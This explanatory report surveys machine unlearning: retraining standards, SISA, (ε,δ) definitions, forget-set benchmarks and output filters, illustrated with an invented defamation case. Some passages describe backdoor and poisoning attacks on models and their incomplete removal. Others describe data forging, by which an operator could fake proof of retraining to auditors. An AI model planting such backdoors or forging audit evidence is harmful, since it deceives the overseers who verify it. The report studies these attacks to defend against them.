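# What machine unlearning should remove: training data, the beliefs they support, or the resulting behaviour

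## Three things a model could be asked to forget

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model to undo something it learned. The field began with personal data, where a person asks a company to delete records about them that it has already used to train a model. It now also covers copyrighted books, knowledge useful for making weapons, outdated facts and habits such as toxic language. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should remove the effect of particular training texts, a claim that the model treats as true because of those texts, or the answers that users see.

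An imaginary case helps distinguish these. *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?* (Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, 2025), an essay on the ethics of unlearning, describes a man named Dorian, whom anonymous forum users falsely accused of fraud. The posts later vanished from the web, but they were already in the training data of a large language model. Because Dorian's name is unusual, the model strongly associated it with the accusation and repeated the charge even in reply to unrelated questions about him. In the original story, the charge never left the forums. This report changes the story so that twelve posts accuse Dorian, two news articles repeat the charge, and the model both asserts the fraud and rates him a poor credit risk when a lender asks. These details, and all numbers attached to them, are invented for illustration.

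### How text becomes weights

A language model is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives a probability for every token that could come next. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Before training, both the weights and the predictions are random.

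Training shows the network a stretch of text and measures how much probability it gave to the token that actually followed. If a post reads "Dorian is a fraud" and the network gave "fraud" one chance in a million, the error is large. The training program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a little in that direction. In its simplest form the rule is

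*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − *η* · *g*(*w*ₜ, *B*ₜ)

where *w*ₜ is the list of all the weights after *t* steps, *B*ₜ is the batch of texts shown at that step, *g* is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step.

The next batch might hold a recipe, a court report and some computer code, and training on it changes the same weights again. Each weight's final value is the net result of the whole run. Even if an engineer had recorded the step that one post about Dorian caused, subtracting it would not undo the post's full effect. Every slope depends on the weights that earlier steps left behind, so without the post, all the later steps would have been slightly different.

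This is why weights have no counterpart to a row in a database. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single training example in a model's weights. An engineer can, however, search the training dataset for Dorian's name, delete the posts, and train a new model on the rest, at great expense. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) compares training data to consumables, such as a cheesecake that Bob cannot hand back once he has eaten it.

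A model's weights do not hold a complete copy of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage using random data, which has no pattern to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. The paper estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, the largest models in the study, with 1.5 billion weights, could hold about 675 megabytes, a small fraction of the text used to train a modern model. Models do memorise some passages almost word for word, but most of what they learn is patterns in the text.

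Models retain more of what is repeated in training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li on invented biographies, in which models stored 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Twelve posts and two articles look negligible by that standard. But *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that models memorise atypical examples most strongly, since nothing else in the data would have led to the same prediction. A rare name attached to a specific crime could plausibly be one of those examples.

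### Where ordinary deletion still works

A chatbot consists of more than its weights. The company that runs it may keep logs of conversations. Some chatbots save notes about a user and feed them into later conversations, a feature usually called memory, and some search an index before answering. These are all ordinary stores of records, so an operator can find the entry that mentions Dorian, delete it and confirm that it is gone. If the accusation had reached the model only through web search, removing the posts and articles from the index would keep it out of later answers.

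It can be hard to tell from outside which part of the system produced an answer. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, complained to his country's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely told him he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year sentence. The privacy group noyb, which filed the complaint with him, says ChatGPT's memory function was off at the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the claim in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It noted that noyb had released only a screenshot, so something earlier in the conversation might have shaped the answer.

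The false answers later stopped. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that noyb credits an update, after which the chatbot searched the web when someone asked about a person. Holmen and noyb still feared that the model retained the claim. Better answers cannot settle that, because a search result changes the model's input without itself changing the weights. Holmen's case also differs from Dorian's because there may be no accusation in the training data to remove. The BBC described the murder story as a hallucination, meaning that the system made it up.

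### From search links to dangerous knowledge

The legal idea behind unlearning developed around records. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google must remove information about the past financial troubles of a Spaniard, Mario Costeja González, from its search results. By October of that year Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Floridi (2023) points out in *Machine Unlearning* that this did not delete the information but only made it harder to reach from within the region. He contrasts this with the UK regulator's demand, after the 2018 scandal, that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica delete the data it held.

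The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang published *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They asked what should happen to everything a system has already computed from a piece of data, which they called the data's lineage. For example, a member of their laboratory deleted a search for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that a friend had made on his laptop, but his phone kept showing him news about the show. Besides protecting privacy, Cao and Yang wanted to undo the harm when an attacker plants false examples in a malware detector's training data, and to remove mistaken entries from recommendation systems.

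Their method suited algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, the program subtracts its contribution from each sum and recomputes the model. One malware detector that took over a day to retrain could forget a sample in less than a second. Bogen and colleagues trace the problem back further, to work on "decremental learning" more than two decades ago. Large language models can't be reduced to a few sums, because each training step depends on the steps before it.

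European law gave this research a clear purpose. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applied since 2018, allows people to demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. Researchers commonly take this right to cover models trained on the data, though Bogen and colleagues warn that this interpretation is open to dispute. An erasure request divides the training data neatly into the *forget set*, which contains the examples the person wants removed, and the *retain set*, which contains the rest.

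The division suited models that sorted pictures into cats and dogs. Generative models, which write text or draw images, can produce far more than anyone could list, and people began to object to their outputs as well as their training data. Triantafillou and colleagues list the aims that researchers have since called unlearning. Some researchers want a model to forget the Harry Potter books or an artist's style. Others target toxic language, knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker has trained into a model. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) extends the idea to programming interfaces that developers have retired.

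Liu sorts the motives for unlearning into access revocation, where someone withdraws data that a company borrowed or took, and model correction, where the developer wants to repair a fault. He thinks correction can have looser guarantees because it is more often desired than legally required. A person who revokes access can, at least in principle, name the records to remove, but a developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of nerve agents has to choose or write a forget set of examples that represent that knowledge. Some of those examples may never have been in the training data, in which case the task can't be described as removing the forget set's influence.

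### What each target would change for Dorian

If the forget set is the twelve posts, their *training influence* is the difference they made to the model when they were included in training. *Data removal* aims to cancel that influence, so that the model behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. But the retain set still contains the two news articles. If those are enough to teach the model that Dorian is a fraudster, data removal can succeed completely without helping him. He could ask for the articles to be removed too, if he knows about them and has some right to withdraw a newspaper's text.

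*Belief removal* targets a claim, wherever the model got it, and whatever rests on that claim alone. A model believes a claim, in a sense that implies nothing about consciousness, when it treats the claim as true across different wordings and uses it in further inferences. Here the claim is that Dorian committed fraud. His poor credit rating should be removed if the alleged fraud was its only ground. If the training data also record a loan that he failed to repay, the rating has other *support*, and some of it should remain.

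Deciding how far to follow such connections is hard. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) ask in *Position* whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Liu wonders whether forgetting Joe Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat.

With *output suppression*, the company changes what users see. It might train the model to decline questions about Dorian's past, or add a filter that blocks any sentence pairing his name with fraud. The accusation may remain in the weights. Dorian would no longer see it, which could be most of what he wants. But the filter would let through a credit rating lowered by the accusation, because the rating need not mention fraud, and a lender couldn't tell why it was low.

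All three approaches should preserve the rest of what the model has learned about Dorian. In the story by Aslam and colleagues, he is also an innovative entrepreneur and a skilled gardener.

### The dispute over the word

Researchers disagree about which of these to call "unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word for data removal. They object that researchers may promise to remove the effect of some data and then report only that the model stopped giving certain answers, which a blanket refusal would also achieve. Triantafillou and colleagues instead call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining", and use "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent.

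In Dorian's case, untraining the twelve posts would leave the articles' influence on the model intact. Unlearning, as Triantafillou and colleagues define it, would treat the posts as samples of a larger body of accusations and aim for a model that had never seen any of those accusations, including the ones in the articles, which nobody had listed. Both definitions measure success against a model trained on less data, but they differ on how much less. Neither covers an output filter. Bogen and colleagues accept that common usage now includes output suppression, but think it arguably has nothing to do with unlearning. Floridi objects to the term "exact unlearning", which many researchers use for retraining from scratch, because he considers that re-learning.

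The broad usage of "unlearning" is probably too well established to reverse. Yoon and colleagues concede that keeping it as an umbrella term with qualifiers would be a reasonable compromise, as long as each qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence of success. For data removal, that evidence is a comparison with a model that was never trained on the forget set.

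## Removing the influence of training data

The standard for data removal is the *retrained reference model*, which a company gets by deleting the forget set and training again from scratch on what is left. To remove the twelve forum posts about Dorian, the company would retrain on everything else, including the two news articles. Suppose that when someone asks about Dorian, the original model has a 0.90 probability of saying he committed fraud, and the reference model has a 0.40 probability. The posts' influence on that answer is the difference, 0.50. The other 0.40 comes from the articles, and perfect data removal leaves it in place.

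By this standard, a method can also remove too much. A model that never mentioned the fraud would suit Dorian better, but it would differ from the reference model by 0.40 and so fail as data removal. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly point out that a reference model often gets forget-set examples right because it learned the general pattern from other data. In those cases, the unlearned model should get them right too.

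### Exact and approximate removal

Two training runs on the same data give different weights, because training starts from random weights and takes the texts in random order. Researchers therefore compare probability distributions over the models that each procedure could produce. Let *D* be the training data, *F* the forget set and *D* \ *F* the retain set. The training algorithm *A* produces a random model *A*(*D*) from *D*, and the unlearning procedure *U* turns that model into *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*). Removal is exact when *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) has the same probability distribution as *A*(*D* \ *F*).

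Short of retraining, hardly any method achieves this for a large network. The usual relaxation comes from Neel and colleagues (2021), who borrowed it from differential privacy, a way of limiting how much any one record can change the result of a computation. A procedure is (*ε*, *δ*)-unlearning if, for every set *R* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D* \ *F*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *R*] + *δ*

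Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*A*(*D* \ *F*) ∈ *R*] + *δ*

Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning, and *e* is the constant, about 2.718. *ε* limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and *δ* is a small allowance for cases that break the limit. If *ε* and *δ* are both zero, removal is exact.

The same inequalities hold for anything computed from the model, including its answer about Dorian. With *ε* = 0.1 and a negligible *δ*, if the model asserts the fraud with probability 0.40 after retraining, it must do so with probability between about 0.36 and 0.44 after unlearning. With *ε* = 2, the limits are so loose that the original model, at 0.90, would satisfy them for this answer without any change. A claim of (*ε*, *δ*)-unlearning therefore means little without the values of *ε* and *δ*.

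Yoon and colleagues also allow other measures of distance, between weights or between behaviours, as long as the comparison is always with retraining on *D* \ *F*.

Training with differential privacy from the start would make some deletions unnecessary because, as Triantafillou and colleagues note, such a model already meets the approximate standard for any single record. The guarantee weakens as the forget set grows. In the simplest case, where *δ* is zero, the bound for *k* records is *kε*, so a model with *ε* = 0.1 per record has a bound of 1.2 for Dorian's twelve posts. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) reject this approach because they want a deleted record to have no influence at all, and differential privacy with *ε* = 0 would stop the model from learning anything. Their technical paper has the same title as Floridi's essay, *Machine Unlearning*.

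### How much one example matters

Triantafillou and colleagues restate two scores that put a number on influence. The *memorisation score*, from Feldman (2020), measures how much an example helps the model to predict that same example:

mem(*A*, *D*, *i*) = Pr[*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] for *f* trained on *D* − Pr[*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ*] for *f* trained on *D* without example *i*

Here *xᵢ* is the input of example *i*, *yᵢ* is its label, and *f* is a model drawn at random from those *A* could produce. If someone has labelled a picture of a cat "chair", a model trained on the picture may learn to answer "chair", while a model trained without it almost certainly won't. The score is then close to 1. An ordinary picture of a cat labelled "cat" scores close to 0, because a model can learn the same answer from thousands of other pictures of cats.

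The *cross-influence* score, from Kulynych and colleagues (2025), measures the effect of example *i* on a different example *j*:

xinf(*A*, *D*, *i*, *j*) = Pr[*f*(*xⱼ*) = *yⱼ*] for *f* trained on *D* − Pr[*f*(*xⱼ*) = *yⱼ*] for *f* trained on *D* without example *i*

In Dorian's case, *xⱼ* could be a lender's question about his credit and *yⱼ* the answer "poor risk". The posts can influence the answer even if the question doesn't mention fraud.

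The scores predict how removing data will change the model. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that removing a forget set with low memorisation and low cross-influence should leave the model as it was. If memorisation is high and cross-influence is low, the model should lose only those examples. If both are high, the model should also get worse on examples that nobody asked to delete.

Both formulas score one example at a time, and the influence of a group isn't simply the sum of its scores. With eleven similar posts still in the data, deleting a single post might lower the probability of the accusation only from 0.90 to 0.89. Twelve scores of 0.01 add up to 0.12, but deleting all twelve posts would lower the probability by 0.50. Likewise, deleting the articles and keeping the posts might lower the probability only to 0.85, although the articles alone can sustain a probability of 0.40.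 A text's influence depends on what else is in the data, so a company that handles deletion requests one by one could truthfully tell each person that removing their text changes almost nothing.

### Retraining only part of the model

Retraining a large network for every deletion request is too expensive, so Bourtoule and colleagues developed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which reduces how much of the network has to be retrained. The operator has to adopt SISA before the first request arrives.

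1. The operator divides the training data at random into *shards*, say 20, and puts each example in only one of them.
2. The operator trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing, so an example can influence only one of them.
3. Within each shard, the data arrive in *slices*. The program trains on one slice, saves the weights, adds the next slice, trains further, saves again, and so on.
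4. To answer a query, the program puts it to all 20 models and takes a vote or averages their predictions.
5. When someone asks for a deletion, the operator finds the shard and slice that hold the example, returns to the weights saved just before that slice, and retrains that one model from there without the example.

If a million examples are split into 20 shards, each shard holds 50,000, so deleting one example means retraining on at most 5 per cent of the data. Slicing reduces the work by up to another third on average, but it requires storing many sets of weights. Removal is exact because the same procedure could have produced the same 20 models if the example had never been in the data.

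The saving shrinks quickly when a request covers several examples. If *K* examples are scattered at random over *S* shards, the operator should expect to retrain on a fraction of about 1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K* of the data. For Dorian's twelve posts and 20 shards, that fraction is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. If the operator had put all twelve posts in the same shard, it would be 5 per cent. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping data that people are likely to withdraw, but warn that this could make predictions less fair if those people belong to particular populations.

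Splitting the data also weakens the model. Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned 8 examples from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as by full retraining, and 18 examples from a set of pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million pictures in a thousand categories, unlearning 39 examples was 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19.45 points, because each model had seen too few pictures of each category. In another experiment, starting from a network already trained on public data closed most of this gap, but retraining a shard cannot unlearn that public data. A language model has to learn rare names and facts from a few mentions each, so training on a twentieth of the text seems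 likely to weaken it considerably.

*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (Cianfarani and Cohen, 2026) cites a result by Gupta and colleagues that SISA's guarantee also fails when people choose their requests after seeing earlier updates. Their choices may depend on how the data was randomly divided into shards, whereas a true retraining would divide it afresh. People make such requests when they watch a chatbot and complain about what it says about them.

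### Examples or concepts

Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish untraining from unlearning. Untraining aims for the reference model *A*(*D* \ *F*), which is trained without the forget set *F*. Unlearning aims to remove a whole concept. Let *F*^full be the set of all examples of the concept in the training data, from which *F* is a sample. A procedure unlearns the concept if *U*(*A*(*D*), *F*, *D*) is indistinguishable from *A*(*D* \ *F*^full), a model retrained without any of those examples.

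A dataset of shapes, with two circles and a star in the forget set, illustrates the difference between untraining and unlearning. After untraining, the model still recognises the two circles, because the retain set contains plenty of others. It fails on the star, because the retain set contains few other stars. After unlearning, the model recognises circles and stars no better than a model that never saw either shape. The two goals diverge more as the model generalises better. If the forget set consists of typical examples that the model never memorised, untraining requires no change to the model, but unlearning requires a large one.

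In Dorian's case, the twelve posts alone don't determine *F*^full, because they could be a sample of all the accusations against him, of everything that forum published, or of all writing about fraud. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that a partial forget set can fit more than one concept, and that listing *F*^full may be impossible in practice. They also leave out very general abilities, such as detecting edges in pictures, because no natural subset of the data accounts for them.

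Yoon and colleagues would call the choice among these readings a policy decision, and therefore outside machine unlearning. One objection they consider is that companies badly need to remove dangerous or defamatory content, and that "making the model forget" describes this well. They agree about the need, but reply that the designer decides how far the removal extends, so two methods with the same name may come with different guarantees. Another objection is that it is enough for the model to stop answering. They reply that this may be all a deployment requires, but it leaves open whether the data still influences the model in other ways.

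Yoon and colleagues also consider the cost of retraining. For a frontier model, one of the largest and most capable, a reference model may be too expensive for anyone to train, and the original data may be unavailable. They argue that the goal stays the same even when it is hard to reach. A researcher can use a stated substitute, such as a smaller model or a copy of the weights saved before the disputed data was added, or make a weaker claim.

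The objection closest to Dorian's situation is that a retrained model may be the wrong goal. It may still repeat the unwanted claim from other sources, and it may invent a false answer where it has lost a true one. Yoon and colleagues accept both points but consider them irrelevant to data removal, which does not guarantee that the model will stop repeating the claim or that its answers will be true. This is consistent, but they are conceding that someone with Dorian's complaint needs something other than what they call unlearning.

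The two papers disagree less than their different terms suggest. If the company could list every accusation against Dorian, it could put them all in the forget set, and retraining without that set would be the standard under both papers. If nobody can make that list, the definition from Triantafillou and colleagues still applies, but it refers to a model that nobody can train. Researchers can then test a method only by planting the concept in the data themselves and recording where they put it.

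### Skills that outlive their examples

The reference model also determines what should happen to a *derived capability*, a skill or tendency that a model gained from some data and can apply well beyond them. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who, without permission, trains a model on mathematical solutions that another company's model wrote, including all the reasoning steps. The training makes the model better at mathematics in general, and the developer later has to make it unlearn the solutions.

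If the developer only trained the model to refuse the questions in that dataset, the model would still solve other hard problems with the skill it gained from the solutions. To test for removal, Yoon and colleagues would give the model new mathematical problems and compare its results with those of a reference model trained without the solutions. The developer may keep the skill if the reference model does equally well, since the rest of the training data was then enough to teach it, but has to remove the skill if the reference model does much worse.

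This result is uncomfortable for developers, who usually want to delete the data and keep the performance. Yoon and colleagues don't object to methods that preserve the skill, but say these methods don't remove the data's influence. The principle seems right if the purpose is to deny the developer any benefit from data it had no right to use. It is harder to justify when the request comes from someone like Dorian, who doesn't care whether his posts also helped the model learn a little grammar.

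Poisoned data give a cleaner test, because an attacker writes them to create a derived tendency, such as a backdoor. Yoon and colleagues report that Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) put exactly the poisoned examples in the forget set, then measured whether the attack still worked. Existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the attack's effect, across several kinds of attack and several model designs. Retraining without the poisoned examples would have removed it, so the methods fell short of the retraining standard they are meant to match, even with a perfect list of what to delete.

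### When part of the bad data goes unnoticed

In practice, developers rarely have a perfect list of the data to remove. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) asked what a developer can do after finding only some of the corrupted examples, for instance by checking a random sample. In one attack, they added a small patch of white pixels to some training pictures and changed their labels, so that the patch became a hidden trigger. In the other, they swapped the labels on half the pictures of two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. They then revealed between 10 and 100 per cent of the corrupted pictures to each unlearning method and measured how well the repaired model classified new pictures of the affected kind.

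Even when Goel and colleagues revealed 80 per cent of the corrupted pictures, retraining without those pictures did not remove the fault. Corrupted pictures made up only about 1 per cent of the training data in the main experiments, but the remaining fifth of them was enough to teach the fault again. Here the retrained model used as the reference is also faulty, so a method that imitates it perfectly will reproduce the fault.

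One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the flagged examples than for the rest of the data, and it removed the hidden trigger when only 10 per cent of the poisoned pictures were known. All of those pictures contained the same patch, so the weights that responded to the known ones probably responded to the others too. The method failed completely on the swapped labels, where the model needs the same weights to recognise real cats and dogs. It also reduced overall accuracy, though *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) later cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent when removing poison. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still describes existing methods as degrading rapidly once the known share falls below 80 per cent.

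A developer could try using the known corrupted examples to find the rest. Goel and colleagues doubt that this will always work. Results in learning theory suggest that it may be impossible when the known set is small and the manipulation is subtle, which is what a competent attacker would aim for.

### From a request to a forget set

A person who complains about a model usually names a topic or a work, and somebody else has to identify the relevant training examples. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, built the benchmark CLEANSLATE to study this step. It contains 4,616 songs from the American charts and 50 books. The task is to stop a model from reproducing 50 chosen works word for word while preserving its knowledge of them and its ability to reproduce other works. This goal concerns the model's output, but data removal also begins with finding the relevant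 training examples.

To measure reproduction, Jha and colleagues cut each work into overlapping windows of 200 characters. They give the model the first 100 characters, *x*, and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100, *z*:

*p*(*z* | *x*) = *p*(*z*₁ | *x*) · *p*(*z*₂ | *x*, *z*₁) · *p*(*z*₃ | *x*, *z*₁, *z*₂) · …

where *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on are the tokens of the continuation. If the product is at least 0.001, they count the window as extractable.

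The lyrics of a famous song can appear in many places in the training data. Jha and colleagues searched one training corpus for Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matches in at least 147 documents. Five-word sequences from the corpus covered 94.2 per cent of the lyrics. Across their sources, they found the words in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that worked the chorus into a description of a sandwich. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched text in a corpus older than the song, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910. Even finding every copy might not be enough, since Jha and colleagues cite evidence that models can complete a passage verbatim after researchers have deleted every exact match from the training data.

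Jha and colleagues built forget sets in two ways. They used standard search tools to find text in the corpora that matched the requested works. As a stress test, they also took every window directly from the works, including the windows used for scoring, which no real operator could expect to know. They then applied three unlearning methods, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU, which adjust the weights in different ways to weaken the model's memorisation of the chosen text. The table gives the average fall in extractable windows for three models, using one of the search tools.

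| Forget set | Unlearning method | Fall for the 50 requested works | Fall for other works |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a corpus search | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| From a corpus search | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| From a corpus search | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% |
| The works themselves | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |

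Ideally the third column would be near 100 per cent and the fourth near zero, but no combination came close. Whenever a method made the requested songs hard to reproduce, it made other songs almost as hard to reproduce. The same forget set also gave 10.5 per cent under one method and 98.2 under another, so one can't judge a forget set apart from the method used with it. Some models also lost general ability. With the works themselves as the forget set, SimNPO lowered one model's average score on six standard tests by 10.4 percentage points.

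These results show that searching for matching text is a poor way to find everything that supports a passage. They don't show that data removal itself fails, because none of the three methods reproduces retraining. Dorian's data may be easier to find than a pop song's, since his name is rare, but a search for it would miss a post that calls him "the gardener from number nine".

### What the weights can't prove

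Suppose the company says it has retrained without the posts. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that nobody can confirm this by inspecting the weights, because different data can lead to the same weights. They compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from many friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants his back, the builder can give him the other friend's unused brick and leave the castle standing.

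This can happen because a training step depends only on the average slope over its batch. A batch that contains one of Dorian's posts may have nearly the same average as some other batch without it. If *B* is the original batch and *B*′ the substitute, the company needs

*η* · ‖*g*(*w*, *B*) − *g*(*w*, *B*′)‖ ≤ *τ*

where *w* is the current list of weights, *η* the step size, *g* the average slope, ‖ ‖ the distance between two lists of numbers, and *τ* the discrepancy that an inspector will tolerate. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since different computer chips round numbers differently. Large batches make substitution easier. For randomly drawn examples, the variance of the average falls in proportion to one over the batch size, so the averages of large batches crowd together. Thudi and colleagues prove that, with large enough batches and enough fresh data, an operator can replace every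 batch in a training run and keep within any tolerance above zero.

They call this *forging*, and it could also undermine a more careful inspection. An auditor could ask for the training log, which lists the batches and the weights saved after each step, and repeat some of the steps. But the company already has the real log, so it only needs to find substitutes for the batches that contain the posts, enter them in the log and present the old weights as new. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For a given step, their program drew random batches without the unwanted example and kept the one whose update was closest to the real one. With batches of 1,000 pictures, the discrepancy was around one millionth.

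Later work disputes how practical data forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that existing forgeries often produce discrepancies several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a training step on other hardware, so an auditor with the full log could detect them. It also reports a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forging methods can't produce a perfect match. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses mathematically which data could imitate a given update, and also finds basic limits on forging.

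These replies make the log more trustworthy, but they don't help an auditor who has only the finished weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a company can make an auditable claim only about the procedure it followed. This fits the formal definitions, since exact removal is defined by comparing the distributions of models that two procedures produce. Bourtoule and colleagues had already observed that different datasets can give identical weights. The argument does show a problem with measuring the distance between an unlearned model's weights and a retrained model's weights and treating a small distance as proof of removal.

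An auditor could instead check the computation as it runs. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys ways to do this, including special hardware that protects the record of training and cryptographic proofs that a program ran as stated. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known forging attacks. The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *ZK-APEX* (2025) calls it impractical to generate cryptographic proofs of full retraining, the procedure people would most like to verify. Thudi and colleagues also warn that verifying the computation is not enough. An operator could run the training as stated but use substitute data chosen by looking at the deleted data, so the auditor would also need to know where the data came from.

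### People who did not ask for deletion

Even perfect, verified retraining can harm someone. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a median. Suppose five people earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and a company publishes their median salary, 40. Alice, who earns 60, asks the company to delete her record. The company recomputes the median without it, just as retraining would. With an even number of records, it publishes the lower of the two middle values, which is now 30. Alice has learned another person's exact salary by exercising her own right to deletion.

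The median reveals somebody's salary even before anyone deletes data, so one could blame the median rather than the deletions. Cohen and colleagues therefore construct a task that the company can perform without compromising anyone's privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. In a simplified version, each person's secret is a number, and no two people share one. The company counts how often each number occurs in the data and publishes how many of these counts leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. An attacker has planted copies of every number, always in multiples of three. To find out whether anyone's secret is 7, he deletes two of his sevens. His remaining sevens give remainder 1, so the published total goes up if someone else's secret is 7 and stays the same otherwise. He then deletes a third seven and moves on to the next number.

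If the company publishes only approximate counts, the attacker can ask about many numbers at once and combine the answers, but this simple attack needs far more planted records than there are victims. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a better-designed task, the attacker can recover almost all of the dataset with very few planted records, and that the number needed can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. The proof covers every unlearning definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including the exact and (*ε*, *δ*) versions.

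They chose these tasks to make the attack work, so it doesn't show that one deletion would make a language model reveal all the private data it has memorized. Milder effects do seem to occur in ordinary networks. Cianfarani and Cohen cite an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, who removed the training examples that were easiest to identify as training data and found that other examples then became easier to identify. Cianfarani and Cohen describe a hypothetical man named Bob, who tests a model before its release, finds that it does not repeat his personal information, and sees no reason to object. The company then processes other people's removal requests and publishes the final weights. That model does repeat his information, but by then it is too late for him to withdraw his data.

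Cohen and colleagues propose a definition to protect people like Bob, whose records remain in the training data. Someone who sees the original model and then submits deletion requests should learn nothing more about the remaining data than the original model and the deleted records already reveal. Some existing unlearning methods satisfy this definition. It does not by itself require the company to remove the influence of deleted records, so a company with obligations to both Alice and Bob would have to meet two standards.

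## Suppressing what the model says

Suppressing a model's outputs costs far less than retraining it. A company can block an answer after the model has written it, train the model to refuse the question, or train it until the unwanted answer becomes unlikely. None of these methods requires knowing what the model would have been like if it had never been trained on the forget set.

### Filters outside the model

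In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that conversations broke off with an error message whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. A report in the AI Incident Database traces this to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user. Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, the name of an Australian mayor. According to the news site TechSpot, Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he was in fact a whistleblower. OpenAI eventually agreed to filter his name.

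The filter did not change the model's weights. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that it blocked the names only in OpenAI's consumer apps, not in its API. A filter is also easy to undo, and by the time TechSpot listed the blocked names, David Mayer's was no longer blocked.

A filter that blocks a name stops the model from discussing anyone who shares it, and would block answers about Dorian's business and garden along with the accusation. A filter that blocks only sentences containing both "Dorian" and "fraud" would allow answers about his garden but miss "he swindled his customers". The operator could have a second model check whether each draft answer accuses Dorian of anything, but this would take extra computation and the second model would make some mistakes.

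Filtering the questions is harder still. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a murderer, had only asked "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?", as Fortune (2025) reports. The question doesn't mention a crime, so a prompt filter would have had to block every question about him. Yet when noyb complained earlier about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could not correct such data but could block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

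### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training changes the weights. Much of the evidence about it comes from the *TOFU* benchmark. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors for it and had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 4,000 pairs, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Since the authors don't exist, the models could have learned about them only from this training. Retraining a reference model without the forgotten authors also takes little compute, because only the last stage of training has to be repeated.

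In the refusal method, the program keeps the questions about the unwanted authors but replaces the answers with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. It then trains the model on these pairs and the original pairs for the other authors. The model learns to reply differently to certain questions, but the training does not require it to lose the facts behind its old replies. Maini and colleagues ask how anyone could tell whether a model that always abstains still has the information.

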